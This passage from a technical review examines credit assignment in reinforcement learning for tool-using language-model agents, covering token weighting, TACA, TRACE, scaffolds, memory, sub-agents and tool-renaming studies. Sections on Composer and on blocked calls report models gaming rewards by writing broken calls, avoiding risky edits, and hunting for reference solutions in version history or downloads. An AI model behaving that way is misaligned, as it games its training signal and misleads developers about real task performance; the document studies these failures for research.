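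In this run, the share of attempts with a tool call rose slightly, from 68% before step 200 to 72% after, although negative tool credit would be expected to reduce calls. The share of calls that ran without error fell from 69% to 48%. The prompt may have sustained tool use, since the paper's template for mathematics requires the model to run code at least once. Negative tool credit and worsening code occurred together, but the measurements do not establish that one caused the other.

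### Longer attempts and repeated calls

The sign of the total also depends on how the algorithm averages. Suppose the successful attempt in the two-attempt example has 200 tokens and the failed one has 800. Tool calls make up 20% of the first and 10% of the second. If each attempt has equal weight, the average tool credit is (0.20 − 0.10)/2 = +0.05. If each token has equal weight, as in the version of GRPO that the paper studies, the average is (40 − 80)/1000 = −0.04. The sign reverses because the failed attempt is four times as long and now has four times the weight.

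The paper expresses the difference as a covariance:

C_token − C_attempt = Cov(Lᵢ, (mᵢ/Lᵢ)Aᵢ) / mean(L)

where Lᵢ is the length of attempt i in tokens. The difference is negative when longer attempts have lower tool credit per token.

Weighting by token turned the credit from positive to negative in 368 of the 500 batches and from negative to positive in five. The credit was negative in 80.8% of the batches, but would have been negative in only 8.2% if each attempt had been weighted equally. The paper's term for this, "amplification", seems too weak, because by this measure weighting by token produced most of the negative totals.

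Retries make failed attempts longer. Near the end of the run, the model called a tool again 89.4% of the time when its first call failed, but only 11.9% of the time when it succeeded. The median length of the text after the first call was 2,048 tokens when the call failed and 107 when it succeeded. The paper's main experiments limit a single turn to 2,048 tokens, so many of the continuations after a failure may have hit a similar limit.

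All four models in the comparison retried more often in attempts that ended with a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-3B's retry rate was 61% in failed attempts and 36% in successful ones. Hard problems probably cause both the retries and the wrong answers. Whatever the cause, if the model repairs its code, gets the right output and then makes an arithmetic mistake, every token of the successful repair gets a negative advantage.

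### A remedy and its results

The paper's remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), has three parts:

- *Advantage Projection* computes the average advantage of all tool tokens in a group. If it is negative, the algorithm adds the same amount to each of them until the average is zero. In the two-attempt example, the average is −40/120 = −1/3, so tool tokens in the successful attempt go from +1 to +1.33 and those in the failed attempt from −1 to −0.67.
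- *Decision Contrast* compares the average reward of attempts that used a tool with that of attempts at the same task that did not. It then raises or lowers the credit on the marker that opens a tool call, and does the opposite to the marker that opens a direct answer. The correction shrinks when either kind of attempt is rare.
- *Supervised Replay* stores tool calls from successful attempts and trains the model to reproduce them in their original contexts.

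Used alone, Advantage Projection can slow the model's learning to avoid a bad tool. In the one-weight model with the poor retriever, searching succeeded 20% of the time and answering directly 40%, and the correct gradient was −0.05. Without the division by the spread, the projection would cancel the negative credit on searching and leave only the positive credit on direct answers, halving the gradient to −0.025. Decision Contrast works against this error because it would measure the lower reward from searching and reduce the credit on searching again.

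The researchers trained four small models on mathematics problems and tested them on six sets of questions, with 32 answers per question.

| Model | Multi-turn GRPO, average accuracy | TACA, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.63% | 33.24% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.90% | 43.51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.59% | 45.97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.61% | 15.17% |

With the 1.5-billion-weight model, TACA also raised the success rate in WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 56.8% to 67.2%. On programming problems, the average score rose from 41.98 to 53.70. However, the score on one of the four equally weighted sources rose from exactly 25 to 50, which suggests that this source contains few problems. Without it, the average gain is about 7 points.

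Removing any one part of TACA lowered the 1.5-billion-weight model's score by 2.66 to 3.03 points, more than half of the total gain of 4.61, so the parts evidently depend on each other. With the two corrections to the advantages but no replay, the model scored 30.21%, only 1.6 points above ordinary multi-turn GRPO. Much of the improvement therefore depends on replay, which trains the model to imitate good tool calls and does not divide the reward.

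These results come from one training seed per setting and from models of at most seven billion weights, so differences of one or two points could be chance. The difference in tool use between TACA and ReTool, another method that trains models to use code, is too large for that explanation. Over the first 100 steps, ReTool averaged 49.17% accuracy on the training problems and called tools in 1.49% of attempts, while TACA averaged 48.09% and called tools in 75.76%. Two agents can therefore earn nearly the same reward when one of them has practically stopped using its tools, so the reward curve is not enough to detect the problem.

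### Credit for individual turns

Other methods give each turn its own advantage, and they differ mainly in what they compare a turn with to judge whether it helped.

The most direct comparison is to return to the state before a turn, let the model continue several times, and use the average result as a baseline for that turn, as *RTPO* (2026) does. The extra continuations take computing time, and an improvement might come simply from more samples. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore compares its method of restoring and continuing attempts with a version of GRPO that uses the same budget for additional complete attempts.

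GiGPO, or group-in-group policy optimization, finds attempts that passed through the same state and compares the actions they took there. This avoids the extra samples but requires states to recur. Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, argue that states seldom recur when an agent works through a command line, because nearly every output can be unique. They instead group commands with a similar grammatical structure, ignoring details such as file names, and compare the results of attempts that used them at the same turn.

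Tao and colleagues avoid comparisons between attempts by estimating progress within one. Their method, *TRACE*, uses a frozen copy of the starting model. After each tool call, the copy reads the attempt so far and the algorithm calculates how probable the copy finds the correct answer, which the agent itself never sees. Let dₖ be the remaining distance after k calls, defined as the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens plus a small constant. The credit for the next call is

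δₖ = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

If the distance goes from 4 to 4 to 2 to 1, the first search gets log(4/4) = 0, the second gets log(4/2) = 0.69, and the third gets log(2/1) = 0.69. The credits add up to log(4/1), which depends only on the first and last distances, so the model cannot collect more of this credit by inserting useless searches. A search may find only a link whose value becomes clear only when the model opens it, so the algorithm also passes some credit back from the next two calls.

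*TRACE* adds this progress credit, with a weight of 0.2, to the ordinary GRPO advantage. If we ignore the credit passed between calls, a search that halves the distance in an attempt with an advantage of −1 gets an advantage of −1 + 0.2 × 0.69 = −0.86. The outcome still dominates, so the useful search is penalized only slightly less than the rest of the attempt.

Even so, the method helped on long search tasks that allowed up to 60 tool calls during training. Averaged over four public tests, a four-billion-weight model scored 34.0 with *TRACE* and 29.5 with GRPO, and a thirty-billion-weight model scored 38.1 and 32.5. Both models improved on all four tests. But local credit can easily go wrong. When the algorithm passed credit back over too many calls, the smaller model's score on the main test fell from 35.6 to 28.9, slightly below the 30.0 of plain GRPO, though this and the other variations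 of the method were each run only once. The method also requires a short, known answer, and Tao and colleagues doubt that it would transfer directly to tasks such as editing several files of code.

Dividing credit more finely does not always help. In the same comparison, the group-in-group method (GiGPO) averaged 26.5 and 29.7, about three points below GRPO at both sizes. In the TACA paper's WebShop experiment, GiGPO reached 65.0%, about eight points above multi-turn GRPO. Su and Wen's argument about recurring states would explain the difference, since attempts in a simulated shop often reach the same page, whereas long searches soon diverge. In *ProCredit* (2026), credit per turn beat a version that spread the same credit over individual tokens by 8.3 points with a four-billion-weight model and 3.6 points with a nine-billion-weight one. With the smaller model, the token version did worse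 than GRPO.

Such methods are also limited in what they can infer from records alone. Zhang defines the credit of an action as the difference in expected reward between taking it and taking a stated alternative from the same state, with everything afterwards following the same rules. An experiment that restores that state can estimate this difference without bias. The record of an attempt, however, may omit something important, such as whether a server was overloaded. Zhang constructs two worlds that produce identical records, although the same action raises the expected reward by one half in one world and lowers it by one half in the other. By Zhang's definition, the progress credit in *TRACE* is a proxy, because it measures how one model's predictions change.

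Even an exact value for every turn would divide credit only among the model's actions. When a search in *TRACE* halves the distance to the answer, the query and the retriever produce that change together, but the credit of +0.69 goes entirely to the query's tokens. If another retriever returned nothing useful for the same query, those tokens would get 0. Restoring a state and trying a different query doesn't separate the two contributions, because both branches use the same retriever.

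## Tools, retrieval, memory and orchestration code as sources of misplaced credit

A retriever affects the credit a query receives because it determines what the query returns. Other parts of a scaffold affect credit by rewriting or deleting text between model calls, or by controlling which of the model's tokens reach the training algorithm.

| Part of the scaffold | Who writes the text | Does it enter the loss? | How credit can go wrong |
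|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine or other tool | The tool | No | A sound query loses probability after a bad result |
| Code that deletes old messages | Nobody | No | Later tokens take the blame for a missing fact |
| Summary of earlier turns | The trained model | Depends on the trainer | A good summary loses probability after an unrelated mistake |
| Frozen sub-agent | A model outside the update | No | A sensible assignment takes the blame for poor work |
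| Parser that repairs calls | The model, then the parser | The model's version only | A malformed call gains probability after a success |
| Rule that blocks calls | The model writes the call, the scaffold the refusal | The call only | Nothing discourages the attempt |
| Filter that drops attempts | The model and the scaffold | No | Some ways of failing escape the penalty |

### A sound query and a bad result

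*Agent Lightning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for training existing agents and illustrates it with a search agent much like the one in *Search-R1*. If the agent's search returns useless passages and its answer is wrong, GRPO penalizes the query as much as the answer, even if the query was good.

PPO can give each token a different advantage, but in this case that is worse for the query. *ClawGym II* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version in which a token's advantage is the final reward minus V, a second network's prediction of that reward from the text so far. Suppose V is 0.7 while the model writes a sound query and falls to 0.2 once poor passages arrive. If the attempt then fails and the reward is 0, the query's tokens get −0.7 and the answer's tokens get −0.2. The passages caused the drop in V, but they can't receive gradient credit, so the query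 gets most of the penalty.

Bad retrieval results, like the tool failures discussed earlier, do lasting harm mainly when they follow one kind of action more often than another. Suppose the retriever finds the answer 70% of the time when the model repeats the whole question and 50% of the time when the model writes a short, precise query. Training will then favour repeating the question, which may work poorly with a better retriever.

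Luo and colleagues also let developers add rewards during an attempt, based on monitoring signals such as a tool call's return status. A reward based on return status gives faster feedback on calls that fail to run, but it doesn't help with irrelevant passages, since a search that retrieves them normally still returns a success status. It can also penalize a good query that reaches an overloaded server.

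### Training through a closed scaffold

In the search agents discussed so far, the training program runs the scaffold itself. Developers increasingly want to train models inside finished agents such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant, whose control flow the training program can't follow. Luo and colleagues connected agents to training at the address where they send their model requests. Song and colleagues use the same arrangement:

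1. The training system starts the scaffold and the task's files in a sandbox, a temporary and isolated computing environment.
2. The scaffold sends each model request to a proxy. The proxy passes it to the current weights and records the exact tokens that went in and came out, with the probabilities of the output tokens.
3. When the attempt ends, a verifier grades the resulting files.
4. The training program arranges the recorded calls in a tree, so that calls with a common history share a branch, and removes branches it considers unsuitable.
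5. With GRPO, every remaining token that the model wrote gets the attempt's advantage, and tokens in a shared branch count once.

Computing the gradient doesn't require access to the scaffold's code, because the scaffold's terms in the derivation don't depend on θ. Song and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on ClawGym-Bench, a set of office, analysis and programming tasks. In OpenClaw, the score rose from 52.64 to 62.62, starting from a model already trained on recorded trajectories. In Claude Code, it rose from 37.06 to 51.87, starting from the original model.

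The training program has no record of why the scaffold made each call. A scaffold may send the same request twice because the first response was invalid or because the server failed to deliver it. Song and colleagues discard the abandoned response in both cases. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a rewrite of the 2025 framework, keeps only the last of several calls with an identical prompt. Both rules correctly ignore network faults, but they can also let the model avoid a penalty for an unusable response.

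Even counting attempts is difficult when one attempt can become several training samples. Scaffolds exchange text with the model, while training works on tokens, and the same text can correspond to different tokens. In an example from He and colleagues, the model wrote "having" as "h" and "aving", but the next prompt encoded it as "hav" and "ing". The recorded calls then no longer form one continuous sequence, so their program starts a new training sample. Summaries and sub-agents also split attempts. In the group's coding runs, only 36% of attempts remained in one piece, and the average attempt produced 2.41 samples.

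Suppose one attempt succeeds and yields three samples, while another fails and yields one. The advantages for this same behavior depend on how the algorithm averages. If it averages over attempts, the baseline is 1/2, and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1. If it averages over samples, the baseline is 3/4 and the advantages are +0.577 and −1.732.

He et al. argue for averaging over attempts, but in their coding experiment this change alone lowered the best validation reward from 35.0% to 33.1%. The reward rose to 38.2% only when they also gave every attempt equal weight in the loss, regardless of its number of samples or tokens. These appear to be single runs, so the ranking is uncertain, but it suggests that the averaging method and the loss weighting have to be chosen together.

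The original framework had a separate module that allocated the final return among model calls. Zhang suggests that separating this task from generating trajectories can matter as much as the allocation method. The 2026 version gives every sample the whole attempt's reward, and He and colleagues leave it to future work to divide the reward better within an attempt.

Song and colleagues also trained one model in both scaffolds at once, with separate GRPO groups for each combination of task and scaffold. Suppose three of four attempts at a task succeed in OpenClaw and one of four succeeds in Claude Code. In a combined group, the average advantage would be +0.5 for the OpenClaw attempts and −0.5 for the Claude Code attempts, purely because of the scaffold. Much of this offset would cancel over many updates, by the baseline argument, but it would add noise. With separate groups, the average advantage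 is zero in each scaffold.

### Memory: deletion by code and summaries by the model

A long attempt eventually contains more text than the model can read at once, so the scaffold has to shorten the history. The limit was 64,000 tokens in Song and colleagues' main experiments.

The simplest way to shorten the context is to delete the oldest messages. Suppose the code deletes a search result, and twenty turns later the model needs a date from it and guesses wrongly. The negative advantage applies to the original search, the guess and everything the model wrote between them. The deletion rule caused the error but produced no tokens, so no update can change it. At best the model learns to compensate, for instance by copying important dates into its recent messages.

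Alternatively, the scaffold can ask the model to summarize the history, and then continue from the summary. Here text that depends on θ becomes part of a later prompt, which seems to break the assumption that the scaffold contains no θ of its own. Writing each call as a prompt pᵢ and a response aᵢ, as He and colleagues do, resolves the problem. The probability of an attempt is

P = ∏ᵢ π(aᵢ | pᵢ; θ) × ∏ᵢ S(pᵢ₊₁ | p₁, a₁, …, pᵢ, aᵢ; h)

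If aᵢ is a summary, S covers only the step that copies it into the next prompt, and the code does this the same way whatever the weights are. The weights enter through π(aᵢ | pᵢ; θ), in the call where the model wrote the summary. The summary's tokens therefore belong in the loss once, at that call. In later prompts they are context, like a retrieved passage.

This argument holds within a single attempt. If the agent saves a note during one task and reads it during another, the second task's reward doesn't reach the note's tokens unless the training program links the two attempts, so the note might be the main reason the second task succeeded and still get no gradient credit for that success.

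Training methods differ in how they treat summaries written during an attempt. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, the samples on both sides of a summary receive the attempt's reward, so training can make a summary written by the model more or less probable. Song and colleagues exclude calls that compress the history from training, because giving them the final reward would cause "ambiguous credit assignment" and noise. They still train on the turns that follow, with the summary as context, so the way the model writes summaries changes only as a side effect of training on other text.

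Training makes a summary that omits a crucial exception more likely if the model later guesses correctly, and makes an accurate summary less likely if the model later misreads a file. However, every query and command in the attempt can be miscredited in the same way, and Song and colleagues train on those. Leaving out the summaries removes noise but also drops terms that belong in the gradient. Neither group reports comparing the same agent with and without training on its summaries, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

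A separate model can also build the memory. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) lists memory construction among the tasks for which researchers now train dedicated sub-agents to serve a frozen main agent. The reward comes from the main agent's results, so a sub-agent that organizes memory well can lose credit because the main agent failed to use that memory.

### Frozen sub-agents

An orchestrator is a model that divides a task into parts and assigns them to sub-agents, which are separate model loops with their own prompts and tools. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report on its model, describes how the company trained an orchestrator while keeping the sub-agents frozen at checkpoints from earlier in training. Moonshot excluded the sub-agents' work from the loss and gave their results to the orchestrator as "environmental observations".

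The Kimi team gives two reasons for freezing the sub-agents, credit ambiguity and unstable training. Credit is ambiguous because the final answer doesn't show whether each sub-agent worked correctly. In the derivation, freezing moves the sub-agents' tokens from the π factors to the S factors, so leaving them out of the gradient is correct.

Outcome credit can still be misplaced. If the orchestrator assigns a sensible subtask and a frozen sub-agent invents the result, the assignment gets a negative advantage, much as a sound query does after a bad search. The orchestrator may then learn to avoid that kind of subtask, even if a better sub-agent could handle it. The Kimi team started with small sub-agents and switched to larger ones during training, so some of what the orchestrator learned about delegation may have been outdated by the end.

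The final reward also did not reliably teach delegation. The report describes "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator falls back on doing everything itself. The team therefore used a reward with three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first part of the reward is for starting sub-agents. On its own, it would encourage the orchestrator to start many of them without dividing the work usefully, so the second part rewards completed subtasks. The last part scores the overall result. The first two parts can still put credit in the wrong place, for example on a trivial subtask that a sub-agent is certain to finish. The team gradually reduced their weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero, so that only the overall result counted by the end of training.

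Time limits also make the outcome depend on the sub-agents. The Kimi team counts the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step and three parallel sub-agents take 5, 8 and 20, the stage counts as 21 steps. One slow sub-agent can therefore use up the limit even if the plan was otherwise good.

On broad search tasks, the system scored 79.0% on a measure of complete and correct results, against 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. These figures compare many agents with one, so they don't show whether frozen sub-agents work better than trained ones. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, calls this the most openly documented industrial case of its kind but finds that the published details aren't enough to reproduce it.

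In *Agent-as-Tool*, Yanfei Zhang (2025) trained a smaller system of this type. A seven-billion-parameter planner wrote requests, and GPT-4o-mini, which was not trained, carried out the searches and returned summaries. Without the planner, GPT-4o-mini with a search tool answered 33.7% of questions exactly right, averaged over four question sets. With the untrained planner the figure was 38.4%, and training the planner raised it to 40.9%. The planner received all the gradient credit, although GPT-4o-mini and the search tool accounted for much of the result.

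The paper also replaces the returned summaries with padding tokens during training. If the padding replaces them in the planner's input as well as in the loss, the update raises the probability of an answer as if the planner had written it without the evidence. An ordinary loss mask avoids this because it leaves the evidence in the context.

When sub-agents run on the current weights, their tokens depend on θ, so excluding them can reverse the direction of the update. Song et al. send every request to the model in training, but exclude the sub-agents' calls for the same reason as the summaries. Suppose a change in the weights makes the model terser everywhere, and the orchestrator's calls contribute +0.03 to the gradient for terseness while the sub-agents' calls contribute −0.05. The correct total is −0.02, but excluding the sub-agents' calls gives +0.03. He et al. keep both parts by giving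 the sub-agents' samples the attempt's reward, which is noisier but doesn't systematically omit anything.

Developers can also train the sub-agent and freeze the main model. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* describes one such system, s3, in which a trained searcher collects documents for a frozen model that answers the question. The searcher's reward is the frozen model's accuracy with those documents minus its accuracy with documents from plain retrieval. This difference measures outcome credit fairly directly, because it shows what the searcher added. But subtracting the plain-retrieval score doesn't change the average gradient update. For any one question, that score is the same whatever the searcher does, so it acts as a baseline.

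Orchestration code can also end a sub-agent's work for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, a sub-agent's task can end for four reasons, and the model chooses only one of them. The code also changes the sub-agents' prompts and tools between assignments. A grade for the final answer reflects these interventions, but training would apply it to the text the models wrote.

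### Repaired calls

Scaffolds often correct small errors in a model's output. He and colleagues note that code that handles tool calls may "parse, normalize, repair, and reserialize" a response before passing it on. Suppose the model omits a closing bracket, the parser adds it, and the task succeeds. The training program uses the tokens the model wrote, so the version without the bracket becomes more likely.

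Training on the repaired text instead would credit tokens the model didn't choose. Song and colleagues avoid this by keeping the original tokens for training and the decoded text for the scaffold. This is correct, but the model learns nothing from the repair itself.

Over many attempts, a perfect parser removes the pressure to write valid calls rather than steadily rewarding invalid ones. In the earlier one-weight model, the gradient towards an action was p(1 − p) times the difference in success rates. Suppose 20% of calls are malformed and valid calls lead to success 70% of the time. The gradient towards malformed calls is then:

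- −0.112 if malformed calls always fail;
- −0.011 if the parser repairs 90% of them;
- zero if it repairs all of them.

The weights may therefore retain an error that costs nothing during training but causes failures in a stricter scaffold.

Parsers can also break correct tool calls. Song and colleagues found that some scaffolds parse the model's output while it is still arriving and occasionally cut off a valid call. The model is then blamed for the failure. They fixed this by waiting until the model had finished its turn and then parsing the output once.

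### Discarded calls and the Composer loophole

Some scaffolds, such as OpenClaw, ask the model to try again after an invalid call. Song and colleagues remove the abandoned calls from training. They also discard a whole attempt if its tree has too many branches, because this usually indicates repeated failures. Discarding this messy data could let a model escape the penalty for failing by writing enough invalid calls, though Song and colleagues don't report that this happened.

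*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a programming editor, trains its Composer model on live use. Users' reactions supply the reward, and Cursor can release updated weights as often as every five hours. At first the team discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by writing broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by including the broken calls as negative examples.

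Training can favour broken tool calls even when they contribute nothing to the gradient, because lowering the probability of valid calls raises that of everything else. Suppose a good result scores +1 and a bad one −1, and the model writes a valid call with probability v. On a hard task with a 20% success rate, valid calls have an average reward of −0.6. The gradient towards valid calls is then −0.6 · v(1 − v), so training shifts probability to broken ones. On an easy task with an 80% success rate, the gradient is +0.6 · v(1 − v), so calls stay valid. If broken calls instead score −1, the gradient on the hard task becomes +0.4 · v(1 − v).

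The loophole depends on the baseline. If the algorithm compared only the remaining attempts at the same task, their advantages would add up to zero and training wouldn't systematically push the model towards broken calls. But a real user's request usually occurs only once, so Cursor probably couldn't make that comparison. Jackson and colleagues don't specify their baseline.

They also found a subtler case that involved no invalid output. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because a question couldn't incur a penalty for bad code. The share of responses with edits fell until the team noticed and changed the reward.

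### Blocked calls

He and colleagues observed their coding agent looking for the reference solution instead of fixing the bug. It searched the project's version history, or downloaded the original source code with command-line tools, a package installer or Python's networking libraries. They disabled the version-control commands, hid the history and blocked general network access.

These measures prevent the shortcut from working, but He and colleagues don't mention a penalty for trying it. If the model runs a forbidden download, gets an error and then repairs the code properly, the download command gets the same positive advantage as the repair. On average, the gradient for a blocked command is about zero if the command doesn't affect the outcome. It is slightly negative only if the command uses up a turn or distracts the model.

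Blocking a tool call that serves as a shortcut stops training from strengthening the behaviour, but does not necessarily remove it from the weights. If an earlier stage of training rewarded the shortcut, the model may still try it, and will succeed in a scaffold without the block. If the scaffold instead removes the tool from the model's list of options, training gets even less information, because a model that never attempts the shortcut can't be penalized for it.

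### Time-outs and crashes

A server crash is weak evidence about the model's work, so dropping the attempt seems reasonable. In the earlier group of eight, with six successes, one genuine failure and one crash, the crashed attempt's tokens got an advantage of −1.732. If the algorithm drops that attempt, its tokens get no credit or blame, and the advantages of the others become +0.408 for each success and −2.449 for the genuine failure. Song and colleagues drop attempts with explicit sandbox failures, such as connection errors and failed starts.

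Time-outs are harder, because the model's choices affect how long an attempt takes. Together AI and the Agentica team developed *DeepSWE* (2025), a coding agent. Its training loss excludes attempts that reach the maximum length, the maximum number of steps or a 20-minute limit, even if the code would pass the tests. The developers argue that an agent may fix a bug early and then edit unrelated files until time runs out, and that a reward would reinforce those edits too. They want to reward only solutions that the agent deliberately submits.

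In the project's comparison with a 14-billion-parameter model, the filter prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. In a training run with the filter, responses also became shorter while the number of steps increased. The project doesn't penalize an agent for running out of time, but it gives submitted code a score of 0 if the code takes more than five minutes to pass its tests. The official test allows 30 minutes, so a correct but slow program can lose credit.

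kalomaze, in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, objects that filters of this kind create a systematic difference between training and use, because users don't discard an agent's overlong attempts. An invented example shows how this can reverse an update. A quick method always finishes and succeeds 50% of the time. A thorough method times out in 40% of attempts and succeeds in 70% of the rest, or 42% overall. If the model uses each method half the time and time-outs count as failures, the gradient towards the thorough method is −0.02. If the algorithm drops the time-outs and uses the average of the remaining attempts as its baseline, the gradient is about +0.04.

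The right value for the thorough method depends on the limit in actual use. If users let the agent finish, the 20-minute limit exists only in training, and dropping the time-outs may give a better estimate of the method's value. If users face a similar limit, dropping the time-outs hides failures that would also occur in use. Together AI's own evaluation also had limits, of 64,000 tokens and 100 steps.

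The evidence that filtering helps is mixed. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that when a reasoning model was trained in several stages, correcting for cut-off attempts in the first stage did not improve later results with longer contexts. That model worked on problems without a comparable scaffold, so the finding may not apply to coding agents.

Crashes can also depend on the model's actions. A command that exhausts the sandbox's memory may produce the same connection error as a network fault, and if training discards every attempt that ends in that error, the command is never penalized. Training programs can check for this by recording which commands run just before the crash in each discarded attempt. If crashes follow one kind of command much more often than others, they are probably not random, and the filter is excluding failures that the update should include.

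## What the weights learn about the scaffold used in training

A model trained with a forgiving parser may keep making errors that a stricter parser would reject. This is one case of a general effect. Training in a single scaffold h looks for

θ*(h) = argmax_θ J(θ, h)

which are the weights with the highest expected reward in that scaffold. The expected reward in some other scaffold h′ doesn't enter the calculation, so training in h can raise J(θ, h′), lower it or leave it alone.

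### How training in one scaffold can hurt in another

In the earlier one-weight model, long training with the good retriever makes the model search every time. It then answers 80% of questions correctly with that retriever but only 20% with the poor one, which is worse than the 30% the untrained model gets with the poor retriever by searching half the time. If training with the poor retriever has made the model stop searching entirely, it scores 40% with either retriever, half the 80% it could reach with the good one.

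In both cases the model learned something true about its scaffold, but training can also teach habits that merely happen to fit it. Suppose the prompt lists a tool named Go. One policy copies the tool's name from the list, and another writes "Go" regardless of the list. Both earn the same reward as long as the tool keeps its name, so J(θ, h) does not favor the first, even though only the first would still write the correct name if someone renamed the tool.

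### Three scaffolds for the same household tasks

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, renamed the tools, among other changes. They used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores such as heating a mug and putting it on a table. Their agent acts through 13 tools, with calls like Go(receptacle="drawer 1"), and has up to 50 turns per task. They wrote three scaffolds:

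- The minimal scaffold describes each tool in one line and returns the plain result of each action.
- The middle scaffold also lists, after every action, which tools the agent can use at that moment.
- The rich scaffold adds longer tool descriptions, with each tool's preconditions, and a line saying what the agent is carrying.

The list of usable tools comes from the simulator's internal state, so it helps more than most real scaffolds could. The original ALFWorld gives even more help by listing every possible action at each step. Kim, Choi and colleagues point out that earlier training studies rarely mention this.

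They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B in each scaffold, using GRPO and GiGPO, the method that also compares actions taken in the same state. Before training, the 7B model completed 7.4% of 274 test tasks in the minimal scaffold and 29.0% in the rich one. After GRPO, it completed 55.6% in the minimal scaffold and 77.9% in the rich one.

A richer scaffold can help simply by producing successes for training to reinforce. When the researchers trained the smaller model only on tasks of medium difficulty, GRPO had no effect in the minimal scaffold, but in the rich one the model reached 69.7% on the full test set. The untrained model had solved none of the medium test tasks in the minimal scaffold, so its training groups probably contained few successes, if any. The study's conference abstract goes too far in calling a scaffold a prerequisite for training the smaller model at all, because training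 on the full mix of tasks raised the same model from 1.3% to 56.0% in the minimal scaffold.

### Help that arrives after training

Developers often improve a scaffold after the model is trained. To test the effect of this, Kim, Choi and colleagues trained models in a minimal scaffold and gave them a richer one only at test time. In all eight comparisons, these models scored lower than models trained in the richer scaffold from the start, by 3.4 to 22.5 points.

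The gaps were largest for the 7B model trained with GRPO. After training in the minimal scaffold, it scored 55.6% there, 55.5% with the middle scaffold and 55.4% with the rich one. The last two scores were 20.7 and 22.5 points below those of the models trained in the middle and rich scaffolds. The extra information had no visible effect, although before training it had raised this model's score by 21.6 points. The model seems to have learned to ignore information it could previously use.

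A large part of these gaps comes from one type of task, which requires examining an object under a lamp. After GRPO in the minimal scaffold, the 7B model solved none of these tasks, although it had solved 18% of them before training. Models trained in the two richer scaffolds solved 86%. By my calculation from the published scores, this category makes up 31 of the 274 test tasks and accounts for nearly 10 points of each gap. The study averages three seeds per result, but the seeds seem to vary only the testing, so one unlucky training run could have produced much of each gap. With GiGPO, the same model's gaps were only 3.4 and 4.7 points.

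Further training in the new scaffold closed part of the gap. The researchers took 3B models trained for 500 steps in the minimal scaffold and trained them for another 100 steps in a richer one. With GiGPO and the rich scaffold, the score rose from 67.6% to 75.9%, compared with 82.1% for a model trained in that scaffold from the start. With the middle scaffold, it rose only from 69.3% to 71.5%, compared with 83.2% for a model trained in that one from the start.

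### Renamed and regrouped tools

The next test changed the tools but kept the same tasks. A mild change renamed every tool and its parameters. For example, Go became NavigateTo. A stronger change also merged the 13 tools into five, and the same action became ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1"). Each scaffold described the new tools correctly, and each model was tested in the kind of scaffold it had trained in.

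| Qwen2.5-7B, training method and scaffold | Original tools | Renamed | Renamed and regrouped | Untrained model, regrouped tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, minimal | 55.6% | 54.3% | 2.7% | 13.5% |
| GRPO, middle | 76.2% | 78.2% | 63.6% | 26.6% |
| GRPO, rich | 77.9% | 74.8% | 53.0% | 35.8% |
| GiGPO, minimal | 81.0% | 74.9% | 33.2% | 13.5% |
| GiGPO, middle | 83.0% | 83.0% | 37.8% | 26.6% |
| GiGPO, rich | 86.9% | 82.5% | 69.6% | 35.8% |

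After GRPO in the minimal scaffold, the model completed 2.7% of tasks with the regrouped tools, while the untrained model completed 13.5%. The untrained model completed only 7.4% with the original tools, so the regrouped tools aren't inherently harder. Training had taught the model habits that hurt its performance once the tools changed.

But training still improved performance with the regrouped tools in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, algorithm and scaffold. Both exceptions were GRPO in the minimal scaffold, and for the 3B model the difference was only 0.2 points.

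Models trained with more help mostly coped better with change, though one might expect them to depend on that help. With GiGPO, the 7B model lost 47.8 points in the minimal scaffold and 17.3 in the rich one when the tools were regrouped. The 3B model also lost least in the rich scaffold with both algorithms. The 7B model with GRPO was an exception, doing better in the middle scaffold than in the rich one.

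This counts against the idea that the model simply depends on the rich scaffold, but it doesn't rule dependence out, because that scaffold was still there during the test. Its long descriptions and lists of usable tools also covered the new tools, and they helped even the untrained model, which scored 35.8% with them and 13.5% without. The robustness may therefore come from the model and the rich scaffold together. A direct test of dependence would train a model in the rich scaffold and then remove the help, but Kim, Choi and colleagues report only the reverse, where the help is added after training without it.

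It is also unclear why richer scaffolds help. Training with the current tool names in the prompt at every step might teach a model to copy them instead of repeating old ones, but the GiGPO model in the middle scaffold was also given such a list and still wrote calls in an invalid format 75.1% of the time with the regrouped tools.

In a smaller experiment in WebShop, the simulated online shop, the two scaffolds had identical tool descriptions, and the richer one only added a line showing which product options the agent had selected. When the researchers split one general clicking tool into five specialized ones, the success rate of a GiGPO-trained 3B model fell from 54.7% to 33.5% without the line and from 65.3% to 61.9% with it. So better tool documentation can't be the whole reason.

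The study covers two small models and two simulated environments. Larger models may read unfamiliar tool descriptions more reliably, so the results, especially the 2.7% figure, may not apply to them.

### Formats, histories and control flow

A model can get used to more than tool names. The KwaiKAT team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists three kinds of overfitting to a fixed scaffold.

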